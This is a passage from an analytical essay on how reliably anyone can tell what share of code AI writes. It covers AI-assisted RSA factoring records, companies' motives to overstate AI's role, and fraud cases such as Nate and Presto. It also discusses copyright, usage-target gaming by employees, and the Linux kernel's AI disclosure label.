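Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who wrote the commentary on Martin Fowler's website, found a more important gap. She argued that all the measures OpenAI described were meant to keep the code tidy and maintainable, and that OpenAI described no verification that the product did what it should. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her objection about verification is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing a bug in the running application, fixing it and recording a video of the result. But he gives no defect rates or test results, so readers can't tell how well these checks work. OpenAI doesn't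 appear to have answered her publicly.

The account is good evidence that a team can build a usable product without typing code. It doesn't show how well Codex would work without the team, and Lopopolo doesn't claim it does.

### Two factoring records

People could dispute whether the software demonstrations produced working results. Two mathematical records from September 2026 don't have that problem, but it is still hard to say who deserves credit for them.

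In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of RSA numbers, each the product of two large secret primes, as a factoring challenge. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu used Devin and Weis used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models, and then ran it on idle machines.

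The previous record, the factoring of RSA-250, dated from 2020. It used the number field sieve, a method that looks for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. For example, 91 is 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, computers first search for huge quantities of partial results, a stage called sieving, and then solve an enormous system of equations to combine them. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives the total computation as roughly 2,700 core-years, of which sieving took 2,450. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. The software, CADO-NFS, is open source.

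The work behind a 2026 record divides roughly as follows.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Earlier mathematicians and programmers | The factoring method and the software that carries it out |
| The agent | Changes that let the software run on GPUs |
| The operator | The choice of target, the instructions and access to the machines |
| The hardware | For RSA-896, about 30 GPU-years of computing in ten days |

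The figures in the last row come from *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). They imply that about 1,100 GPUs ran at once on average, and few people who want to break a factoring record have access to that many.

Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing as RSA-250, or around 8,100 core-years. RSA-896 is ten digits longer than RSA-260, so it should need even more. If 30 GPU-years replaced at least 8,100 core-years, then by this rough estimate each GPU running the new code did the work of at least 270 of the older cores. The estimate can't separate the speed of the chips from the quality of the agent's changes, since each would have been of little use without the other.

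It also isn't clear what would have happened without the agents. For six years, nobody announced a larger factorisation, though the software was free and GPUs were getting much faster. Then two people did it within 16 days, using agents from different companies. This suggests the agents removed an obstacle, probably the slow, specialised work of adapting the software. But both people worked at AI companies and could use large numbers of idle GPUs. A skilled GPU programmer with the same machines might have done it too, perhaps after several more months.

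### Correctness and origin

Lu's answer could be checked with one division, but finding out how he got it took much longer. He announced a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260", and credited "good old paper and pencil". In the first days, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently not used AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports from Devin. Another Cognition engineer suggested that Lu had spent at least seven months testing primes "by hand", with ordinary computer assistance. The magazine presumed that he had tried random primes until one worked.

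A computer could not have found the 130-digit factor of RSA-260 by luck, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. Later reports, such as kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited GPUs and AI agents. The factor was correct, but it was equally consistent with every account of how it was found. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, was clearer from the start, describing the number as one "I factored with Claude", though this description still leaves unclear what Weis and Claude each did.

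The same distinction applies to mathematical proofs. Eisele mentions Anthropic's November report that a research version of Claude had found a proof separating VP from VNP, two classes of algebraic problems. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, but it can't determine whether a model or a mathematician wrote it.

For most software, even correctness is less certain, because a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done. His compiler passed 99 percent of its tests, which is good evidence that it usually produces correct programs, but no test result could show whether Carlini or Claude thought of a particular fix.

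The best evidence of what came from the person and what came from the model is a log of the whole run. It should include the original prompts, every message from a person, the agent's actions and the results of its commands. Such logs often exist. Carlini's harness saves each session to a file named after the commit the session started from, and Cursor recorded its agents' messages and actions with timestamps so that staff could replay them. Cursor's log could probably show who repaired the browser. For the factoring records, a log would show whether the operator suggested the main changes or just asked for a faster program.

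A log can leave out ideas that the operator worked out elsewhere before typing the first prompt, and the person who publishes it can delete failed runs or awkward messages. Such deletions would be harder if outside evaluators had access to the original records. A log of one run also can't show how often the model succeeds.

Measuring a model's success rate requires rerunning the task from the same starting point, with the same model, prompts and harness. At 95 percent confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below about 74 percent. Ten more runs of the compiler project would have cost about $200,000 at the original price, which is a lot for an independent researcher but not for an AI company. The reruns would also need the original model, because a newer model's training data may include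 the published compiler.

Researchers could test Claude's coding contribution to the RSA-896 record without repeating the 30 GPU-year computation. They could give Claude the original software and Weis's prompts, then check whether the GPU version it writes can factor a much smaller number. Giving the same job to skilled GPU programmers without an agent would show how much time Claude had saved.

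## Why people claim or deny that AI wrote their code

Hardly anyone reruns a project to find out what the model contributed. Most public claims rely on the account of a person or company that took part and usually has something to gain from the answer.

### What companies gain from the claim

The most obvious motive for claiming that AI wrote the code is sales. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor all sell coding tools, and reporting that AI wrote a large share of their own code advertises those tools. Jeff Wang's figure for Windsurf appeared in a case study that Anthropic published, so it promoted both companies.

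Investors are another audience for these claims. Google's executives gave several of their percentages on earnings calls. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at close to $700 billion, and shareholders want to know what they will get for it. Roytburg also notes that the rise in Anthropic's value accounted for nearly half of Amazon's recently reported profits. Amazon therefore gains when people think highly of Claude, even if they buy nothing from Amazon.

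A company that is cutting jobs or freezing hiring can say that AI now does the work, which sounds better than admitting to weak demand or earlier overhiring. In December 2024, Marc Benioff said that Salesforce would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI, including its own agents, had raised productivity by more than 30 percent. The statement both explained the freeze and advertised Salesforce's agents. It is poor evidence of what the AI did, because nobody outside Salesforce knows how many engineers the company would have hired without AI.

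Forecasters want their forecasts to come true, which is why Greenblatt distrusted Amodei's offhand remarks about the 90 percent prediction. Anthropic also warns that AI may soon speed up its own development, and a high share of AI-written code supports the warning. Such a warning can be sincere and still affect which figures a company publishes. People who have predicted slow progress have the same reason to prefer low figures.

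A company that gains from saying AI writes most of its code may be telling the truth, but its claim is much weaker evidence than the same claim from a company with nothing to gain. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that AI writes most of a company's code, and that the company would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true. If it were false, a company with nothing to gain might still say so 10 percent of the time, and one with a strong motive 60 percent of the time. Hearing the claim should then raise your estimate to 90 percent for the company with nothing to gain (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1)) and to 60 percent for the one with a strong motive (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

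Statements that go against a company's interest, such as Anthropic's caution about its own eightfold figure, deserve more weight. People's motives don't reliably predict what they will say. Eric Lu worked for the company that sells Devin, but he first credited his factoring record to paper and pencil.

### Human work sold as AI

In two legal cases, companies allegedly presented human work as AI. Neither company sold code, but the official documents describe in unusual detail how the claims differed from the work.

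In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, an app marketed as able to complete purchases on any shopping site with a single tap (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app could do this "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million partly on that basis. They say the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

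Nate had a dashboard that showed the automation rate. According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the data was a trade secret. If that is true, any investor who saw the dashboard would have known the rate. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and he pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

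Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in January 2025. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains formal findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied.

The SEC found that every unit in commercial use before September 2022 used another company's speech recognition, though Presto called it "our technology". Presto then began installing its own system, which turned customers' speech into text, but workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version, tested from June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders. In five registration statements for share offerings, filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking.

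Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. These counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so even if a worker in India entered the entire order, it could count as "non-intervention". In January 2023, an executive objected that the company was giving investors the 95 percent figure when "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but imposed no fine after considering its finances.

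A claim about code could mislead in the same way. If "no human intervention" means only that nobody typed in the editor, the claim could omit that an engineer rewrote the agent's instructions forty times.

The Presto case also weakens Greenblatt's argument that formal documents deserve more trust than interviews. Presto made its claims in official filings, and the SEC found that nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking them. Because the claims were in official filings, though, the SEC could later act on the false statements without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

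Builder.ai, a London company, sold apps that it promised to make with the help of an AI called Natasha. After it became insolvent in May 2025, many news outlets reported that the AI was really 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then withdrew it in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* after interviews with former employees. They said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used GPT and Claude. The Financial Times traced the 700 figure to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

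The correction is convincing on the main point, because by 2024 a company that wanted to fake a coding AI could have used a real one, which would have been cheaper and much faster than 700 people. The former employees have an interest in denying the story, since they feared it would hurt their careers. But they also described a large human workforce: 300 engineers at Builder.ai itself, who built internal tools among other things, and between 500 and 1,000 developers at outsourcing firms, who helped make apps for customers.

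The company didn't entirely hide these people. In 2021 it advertised Natasha as working with a "network of geeks". Neither version of the story includes the share of customers' code that Natasha generated, which we would need to judge whether the company oversold its AI.

The known investigations of Builder.ai concern money. The company gave creditors a 2024 sales forecast of $220 million, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). Combs (2025) reported that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had sent subpoenas to current and former staff just before the insolvency. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, and the company had denied any misreporting, and the state of the US inquiry is unclear, as NeuronFeed notes. In India, investigators filed a criminal complaint against Duggal in 2026 over funds from a defunct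 electronics manufacturer, according to Crosby's *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (2026). So Builder.ai is a poor example of proven fakery, although people often cite it as one.

### Copyright and other reasons to stay quiet

A company that gives AI too much credit for its code can also weaken its claim to copyright. In the United States, copyright covers only what a human author created. The US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. The Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People who use AI as a tool keep the copyright in their own expression, which can include their own text where it remains recognisable in the output, creative changes they make to the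 output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated parts.

Courts have since confirmed that copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with the Copyright Office and named his machine as its only author. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler's application had claimed no human contribution, so the ruling doesn't settle how much human contribution is enough.

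Under guidance the Copyright Office issued in 2023, a company registering partly generated code must disclose any generated material beyond a trivial amount, exclude it from its claim and briefly describe what the human author did. Suppose an agent wrote 40 of a program's 50 files, and engineers wrote the other ten and decided how all 50 fit together. The company could claim the ten files and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but would have to exclude the generated code in the other 40. Applicants who knowingly give false information risk losing the benefit of the registration in court.

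Copyright law also judges contribution differently from how an engineer would. It protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself or what a program does. An engineer who chose the problem, specified the behaviour and rejected three bad designs may have made the project succeed, yet own very little of the text the agent produced.

A company that says AI wrote 90 percent of its code therefore gives a useful argument to anyone it later accuses of copying that code. Google and Anthropic publish high percentages anyway, probably in part because they keep most of their code secret and trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. Companies that sell or publish source code should have a stronger motive to deny that AI wrote it.

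Concerns about liability and trust could also lead companies to hide their use of AI. A company that has said AI wrote its code may regret it if the code reproduces someone else's licensed work or causes an expensive failure. Customers may also worry about who will maintain the code. Direct evidence of companies hiding AI use for these reasons is scarce, but a company that stays silent leaves no statement to examine, so the motive may be more common than the documented cases suggest.

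### Employees with a usage target

Employees also have reasons to exaggerate, and reporters have documented these much better. The usual measure of AI use is the number of tokens that models read and write for each person. An employee at Meta built a ranking called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours to raise their token counts, according to The Decoder.

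The ranking disappeared two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee who built it had chosen to remove it. Staff had a reason to care about such numbers, because Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026.

At Amazon, employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them usage wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway, as Roytburg reports. Such a promise may do little good if everyone can see the usage numbers. Amazon later scrapped its ranking, according to a late May 2026 Financial Times article that Generative AI for Curious People cites.

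Gergely, in *The Pulse*, gives the most detailed accounts, from unnamed engineers at several companies. At Salesforce, a program on each developer's computer showed a minimum expected spend, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some developers met it by asking for software that had nothing to do with their jobs. An engineer at Microsoft, where internal dashboards also track the percentage of code written by AI, described three ways of using more tokens:

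- asking a model questions that the documentation already answers
- having it build prototypes of features and then throwing them away
- giving work to the agent by default, even when doing it by hand would be much faster

These habits affect the published figures differently. Answers to questions add no code. Discarded prototypes raise the AI share only if the count includes unmerged code, as the higher of Anthropic's two figures does. Using the agent by default can also raise the AI share of merged code.

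A developer who merges 1,000 lines a month might use an agent for 600 of them because it saves her time, and write the other 400 herself. To raise her AI share, she could give the agent 300 of those too, even though that takes longer. Her share would rise from 60 to 90 percent while her output stayed the same or fell. An audit would find nothing wrong, because the figure is accurate. Meta's target for its engineers could encourage this.

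A target can also be useful, because experienced programmers may not try a new tool without a push, and they need practice before it helps them. Shopify built an early usage ranking for this reason. It later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering checks what the heaviest users are doing, which makes pointless use embarrassing.

People who recommend heavy use of AI may also have a financial interest in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce most tokens.

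All this reporting relies on a small number of engineers. It is good evidence that people inflate their AI use at several large companies, but it doesn't show how many do it or how much it changes any company's share of AI-written code. A few people who leave agents running could greatly increase a token count while hardly changing the code.

### What admitting AI use costs a developer

In other settings, developers have reasons to hide their use of AI. Some open-source projects refuse AI-written contributions. Business Insider reported in early 2025 that Amazon could disqualify job applicants who used AI tools in interviews, so a candidate might have had to hide AI use when applying and exaggerate it after being hired. Contractors who bill by the hour also have a reason not to mention a tool that saves them time.

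People may also claim or deny that AI wrote their code because of what colleagues will think of them. Researchers can measure such opinions by showing people identical code with different labels. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such experiments, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Singh and colleagues. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu ran a third and described it in Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025). *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest.

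| Experiment | Participants | What the label said | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A man, a woman or a machine wrote the change | Slightly fewer acceptances |
| Gai, Hou and Tu | 1,026 engineers at one company | An engineer wrote it with or without AI | The engineer's competence rated 9% lower |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | A person or an AI wrote the revision | No clear effect on acceptance |
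| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers at Microsoft | An engineer did or didn't use AI | No detectable effect |

Huang and colleagues' study predates language models and used the label of an automated repair program, so it is the least relevant to current tools.

Gai and colleagues studied engineers at a large Chinese technology company where only 41 percent of engineers had tried the company's AI coding tool after a year of promotion. Participants rated one piece of Python code. The average penalty for AI use was 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a typical engineer from the middle of the ratings to about the 38th percentile. The penalty was 0.46 among reviewers who didn't use AI themselves and 0.02 among those who did.

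Reports disagree about how the penalty varied with the author's gender. LeadDev reports a penalty of 6 percent for men and 13 percent for women, rising to 26 percent when men who didn't use AI rated women who did. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai said that men received no penalty. Both could be true if the 6 percent difference was small enough to be due to chance. In both accounts, women had more to lose by disclosing AI use.

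In October and November 2025, engineers at Microsoft completed 1,788 code reviews, four each. A sentence in the commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and another label gave the author's rank. Butler and colleagues' results rule out a competence penalty even half as large as the one Gai found. But reviewers did think less of the same code when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

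The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nearly 98 percent of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code. If Gai's figures for users and non-users applied there, the average penalty would be about 0.03 standard deviations (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.46), too small for Butler and colleagues to detect. This suggests the penalty fades as reviewers start using AI themselves.

The Microsoft result has weaknesses, though. The researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI. Only 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 comments on the other code. If many people missed the label, the study would understate the label's effect. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though that is no reason to doubt the numbers.

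Developers still say they treat AI-written changes differently. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 64.9 percent trusted pull requests by AI less than those by people. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9 percent would block a pull request by AI, while 19.4 percent would block one by a person. These answers don't contradict the Microsoft experiment, because Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that an AI had largely written, while the label at Microsoft described a person who had used AI for help. Respondents may also have been thinking of real AI-written changes that were worse than human ones, in which case their distrust would be reasonable.

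The penalty appears more often outside programming. Butler and colleagues describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading. The software company Atlassian showed nearly 1,000 office workers identical output. The workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if that colleague had disclosed using AI.

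A developer's decision to disclose AI use depends on the reaction they expect, which may be worse than the one they would get. Gai and colleagues found that engineers who expected a larger penalty were less likely to use AI at all. Gai also thinks people who have to report their AI use might lie about it. That is plausible, but the experiments measured how reviewers react to disclosure, not how many developers conceal AI use.

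### Why the errors don't cancel

Some people gain from overstating AI's part in writing code and others from understating it, but this does not mean that the truth lies in the middle.

| Who | Gain from overstating AI's part | Gain from understating it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells AI tools | Sales and investment | Fewer questions about liability |
| Company that is cutting jobs | A better explanation for the cuts | Little |
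| Company that sells or publishes its code | A modern image | A stronger copyright claim |
| Employee with a usage target | Approval from managers | Little |
| Developer with sceptical reviewers | Little | Better ratings and easier approval |
| Contributor to a project that bans AI | None | Permission to take part |
| Contractor paid by the hour | Little | More hours to bill |
| Forecaster | Support for a prediction of fast progress | Support for a prediction of slow progress |

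Overstatements and understatements of AI's share would cancel out only if they were equally large and affected the same figure, but they mostly affect different figures. Companies that want to overstate AI's share publish percentages, while developers who want to understate it remove AI signatures from their commits. Suppose the true share is 50 percent, the published figure is 80 percent and a count of signatures gives 20 percent. The average of the two figures happens to be correct. If the true share then rises to 80 percent, the published figure might rise to 95 percent and the signature count to only 25 percent, because many developers still remove the signatures. The average would then be 60 percent, which is 20 points too low.

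Even within one company, staff can go from under-reporting AI use to over-reporting it. Suppose the AI share of a company's code rises from 40 to 50 percent over two years. At first, staff worry about looking incompetent and report 30 percent. By the end, they have a usage target and report 60 percent. The reported share has doubled, while the real share has grown by a quarter. This kind of shift is quite likely. The results from Gai's company and from Microsoft suggest that the worry about looking incompetent fades as AI use spreads, and the usage rankings appeared at companies where it had already spread.

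## Disclosure rules and how they shape public judgement

The easiest way to find out whether AI helped with a change is to ask the person who submitted it. Some open-source projects require contributors to disclose whether they used AI, some forbid using it, and others require only that a person take responsibility for the code.

| Rule | What the contributor must do | Example | What a maintainer can check |
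|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Submit no AI-written code, or get approval first | Gentoo, NetBSD | Very little |
| Label | State in the commit that AI helped | The Linux kernel until autumn 2026 | Whether the label is present, but not whether it should be |
| Responsibility | Review the code and answer for it, whoever wrote it | The Linux kernel now | Whether the code works and the contributor can explain it |

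Gentoo, a version of Linux, adopted its ban in 2024. NetBSD, a separate operating system, requires written approval before anyone commits AI-generated code.

A ban probably keeps out some AI code, because many contributors follow rules, but it also gives the others a reason to hide their use of AI. Maintainers who suspect them have the same problem as in the media player dispute, where nobody could prove who had written the code. A project with a ban should therefore have almost no commits labelled as AI, however much AI its contributors use.

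Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. The claim may be true of well-known projects with many outside contributors, but it is hard to believe for open source as a whole. *Agentic Much?* found visible traces of AI use in more than a fifth of the established GitHub projects it studied.

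### The Linux kernel's label

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers argue about their rules in public e-mails, so we can follow what happened to its disclosure label in unusual detail.

At a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI. He promised to draft one but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, asked contributors to add a line such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` to any commit that AI had helped with. It also barred AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code.

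When the label was introduced, nobody had updated the script that checks kernel changes for mistakes. According to *checkpatch* (2026), a fix proposed at the end of April, the script gave a warning and an error for every correctly written label, so contributors who followed the documentation couldn't pass the check.

By July some developers wanted to drop the label. In a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for having it. Maintainers could find the commits a model had contributed to if a court ruling went against that model, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't say whether either use would ever matter. Jeff Layton, quoted in Lever (2026), proposed removing the requirement because people followed it inconsistently, it gave AI companies free advertising, and its purpose was unclear.

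The developers first compromised on a shorter label, `Assisted-by: LLM`, which left out the model's name. This ended the free advertising and suited developers testing unreleased models, whose names might be secret. Theodore Ts'o raised the secrecy problem in a message that Chehab (2026) quotes. But the new label didn't serve either of Corbet's reasons, because both depended on knowing which model had helped.

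Compliance was low throughout. Corbet counted 706 labelled commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. In another message, Corbet attributed much of the low compliance to contributors not knowing the rule. Others knew it and left the label out. Corbet noted in a July patch that at least one maintainer deleted labels before accepting changes. A missing label therefore didn't necessarily mean that the contributor had failed to disclose.

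Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, argued that nobody could enforce the rule. In a message that Koolstra (2026) quotes, he wrote that contributors can deny using AI even when a change shows many signs of it, because "there is no definite proof." Since the rule then penalises only people who disclose, he expected them to stop disclosing.

The strength of this incentive depends on how often maintainers catch people who hide AI use. Suppose they accept 70 percent of unlabelled changes but only 60 percent of equally good labelled ones, and reject any change when they catch its author hiding AI use. Hiding it then gives a change a better chance of acceptance unless maintainers catch at least one case in seven (0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6), which would be hard without proof.

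The penalty for disclosing may be smaller than that, since the experiment at Microsoft found none. Hiding AI use may not help much either, because reviewers also act on suspicion. Jori Koolstra says he doesn't bother with a newcomer's small fix if it "reeks of AI", whether or not it is labelled. This saves maintainers time, but it must sometimes hurt people who wrote their own code.

In October Levin proposed removing the label. Only about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who in July had wanted people to follow the rule, now supported dropping it. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought that developers should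 understand their code and be free to choose their tools.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer asks for the label. It makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing AI-generated code, complying with the licence and signing off the change. When an AI assistant finds a bug, it must normally try to build a test that reproduces the bug, write a fix, confirm the fix works, and state plainly what it couldn't test. The assistant must not send anything to the maintainers itself.

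Maintainers can enforce more of this than of the label, because they can run the test, try the fix and ask the contributor to explain it. They still can't tell whether the contributor read the code before signing off, but they know whom to blame if it fails.

### What the kernel's numbers can't answer

The share of commits labelled as AI-assisted is the share made with AI multiplied by the fraction of those that people label. A 10 percent count could mean that AI helped with 20 percent of the kernel's commits and people labelled half of them, or that it helped with 80 percent and people labelled one in eight. The rise from 5 to 10 percent between the two versions could come from more AI use, better compliance or both. The two counts also cover different stages of a release, which makes the comparison less reliable.

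Torvalds joked in September that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026) points out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already had a label for disclosing AI use that could settle the question. Counting the labels would have been worthwhile, but a low count would have proved little because so many contributors left the label out.

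By November, Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* in Tom's Hardware. He is well placed to know what maintainers send him, and he doesn't sell a coding model. But outsiders can't check his claim by counting labels, because contributors no longer have to add them.

Some of the information may survive elsewhere. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a change came about and would like contributors to say so in the cover letter, the e-mail that introduces a set of changes. Reviewers can use that information when it matters most, but it doesn't normally go into the individual commits, so a researcher would have to match the mailing list's archive to the Git history.

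The blog post objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI code is to blame. That is a loss, but a smaller one than it sounds, because with so few commits labelled, many AI-written faults would probably have been in unlabelled ones anyway.

The kernel's developers also discussed labels that would have given more detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev taught his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which lists the tasks the model helped with. Another developer, quoted by Brauner (2026), suggested labels ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the model did everything and the submitter understands none of it. Such labels give some idea of what the model contributed, which "LLM" alone doesn't. They still rely on the submitter's honesty, and someone who understands none of the code is unlikely to admit it.

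AI is also used in parts of the process that no authorship label covers. Posch reports that the kernel project now has a budget for Meta's models, which review changes and help write and edit commit messages. If a model rewrites the message on a change that a person wrote, the message becomes a poor clue to who wrote the code. This is a problem for classifiers like Ghaleb's, which got most of its information from commit messages.

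### Who signs by default

Few projects require developers to disclose AI use, so most disclosure on GitHub depends on developers' habits and their tools' settings. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) studied 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, dated from January 2023 to December 2025, and sorted the commit messages by how they referred to AI.

| What the message does | Example | Share of commits |
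|---|---|---|
| Credits AI explicitly | "generated by Copilot" | 29.5% |
| Acknowledges AI's help | "ChatGPT helped" | 1.0% |
| Only mentions a tool | "Adding Copilot support" | 64.8% |
| Doesn't mention AI | | 4.8% |

The paper's summary describes the first three groups together as "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)". But Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them were bound to mention one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common AI use is in commits generally. A commit that adds Copilot support to a program may also be entirely human work.

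Some of the search terms have other meanings. "Cursor" is also the mark that shows where typed text will appear, and "Cody" is also a first name. A commit that fixes a blinking cursor could count as a mention of AI. In Kraishan's checks, the sorting agreed with human judgement about 94 percent of the time, but most of the disagreements involved messages that only mention a tool.

The 29.5 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers who use AI disclose it. Developers explicitly credit AI in 97 percent of the 4,357 messages that clearly indicate it helped. Those who used AI but didn't disclose it don't appear in the search results unless they named a tool for some other reason.

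Disclosure varied most between tools. Kraishan found that 80.5 percent of commits that mentioned Claude gave it explicit credit, compared with 9.0 percent of those that mentioned Copilot. He suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency led Claude's users to see disclosure as expected, while Copilot's help seemed too ordinary to mention because it is built into the editor.

A simpler explanation is that Claude Code signs its commits by default, while Copilot's code completion doesn't sign anything. Suppose 100 developers use each tool. In both groups, 10 always credit AI, 10 never do, and 80 leave the settings alone. Claude Code would get credit from 90 developers and Copilot from 10, even though both groups have the same attitude to disclosure.

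Copilot's history gives some support for this explanation. In data from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot configuration files in 92,276 projects but Copilot's marks in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits. GitHub's later agent, also branded Copilot, commits under its own account and had more than 1.1 million visible commits by the following autumn.

Defaults could also explain much of the rise in explicit credit over time. Kraishan reports that it rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40 percent in late 2025, which he sees as a rapid change in norms. Suppose developers credit Claude in 80 percent of the commits that mention it and other tools in 7 percent, and neither rate changes. If commits mentioning Claude went from none of the sample to 45 percent of it, the overall rate would still rise from 7 to 40 percent (0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 7). Kraishan also lists growing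 use of Claude among the likely causes. Explicit credit for Copilot rose too, from zero to 7.4 percent, so norms or settings probably also changed a little.

A developer can usually change an agent's default for signing commits. Robbes and colleagues note that some agents have configuration files that control how the agent is identified in commits. If such a file is public, it can reveal that a project uses an agent and has turned off its signature. But many developers keep their settings on their own machines, where nobody else can see them.

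### Do reviewers punish disclosure?

Kraishan also examined how people responded to 3,239 pull requests linked to these commits.

| | AI credited explicitly | AI tool only mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 311 | 2,897 |
| Average number of comments | 3.68 | 3.05 |
| Share of comments with a question | 38.4% | 31.2% |
| Average sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Explicit credit was associated with 21 percent more comments, and a comment was 23 percent more likely to contain a question. The tone was very slightly more negative but close to neutral in both groups. Kraishan interprets this as curiosity rather than hostility, and the figures don't suggest a backlash.

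The comparison can't show what would have happened if the same developers had not disclosed their AI use, because the second group is made up of changes that mention an AI tool for any reason. A change that adds Copilot support to a program, for example, may get fewer questions because it is routine. The measures are also crude. The sentiment score is based on counts of words such as "excellent" and "bug", so a friendly discussion of a bug can look negative.

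The result for Claude also makes it doubtful that disclosure itself caused the extra questions. Developers credited Claude far more often than any other named tool, yet only 21.5 percent of comments on pull requests that mentioned it contained a question, well below the average for either group.

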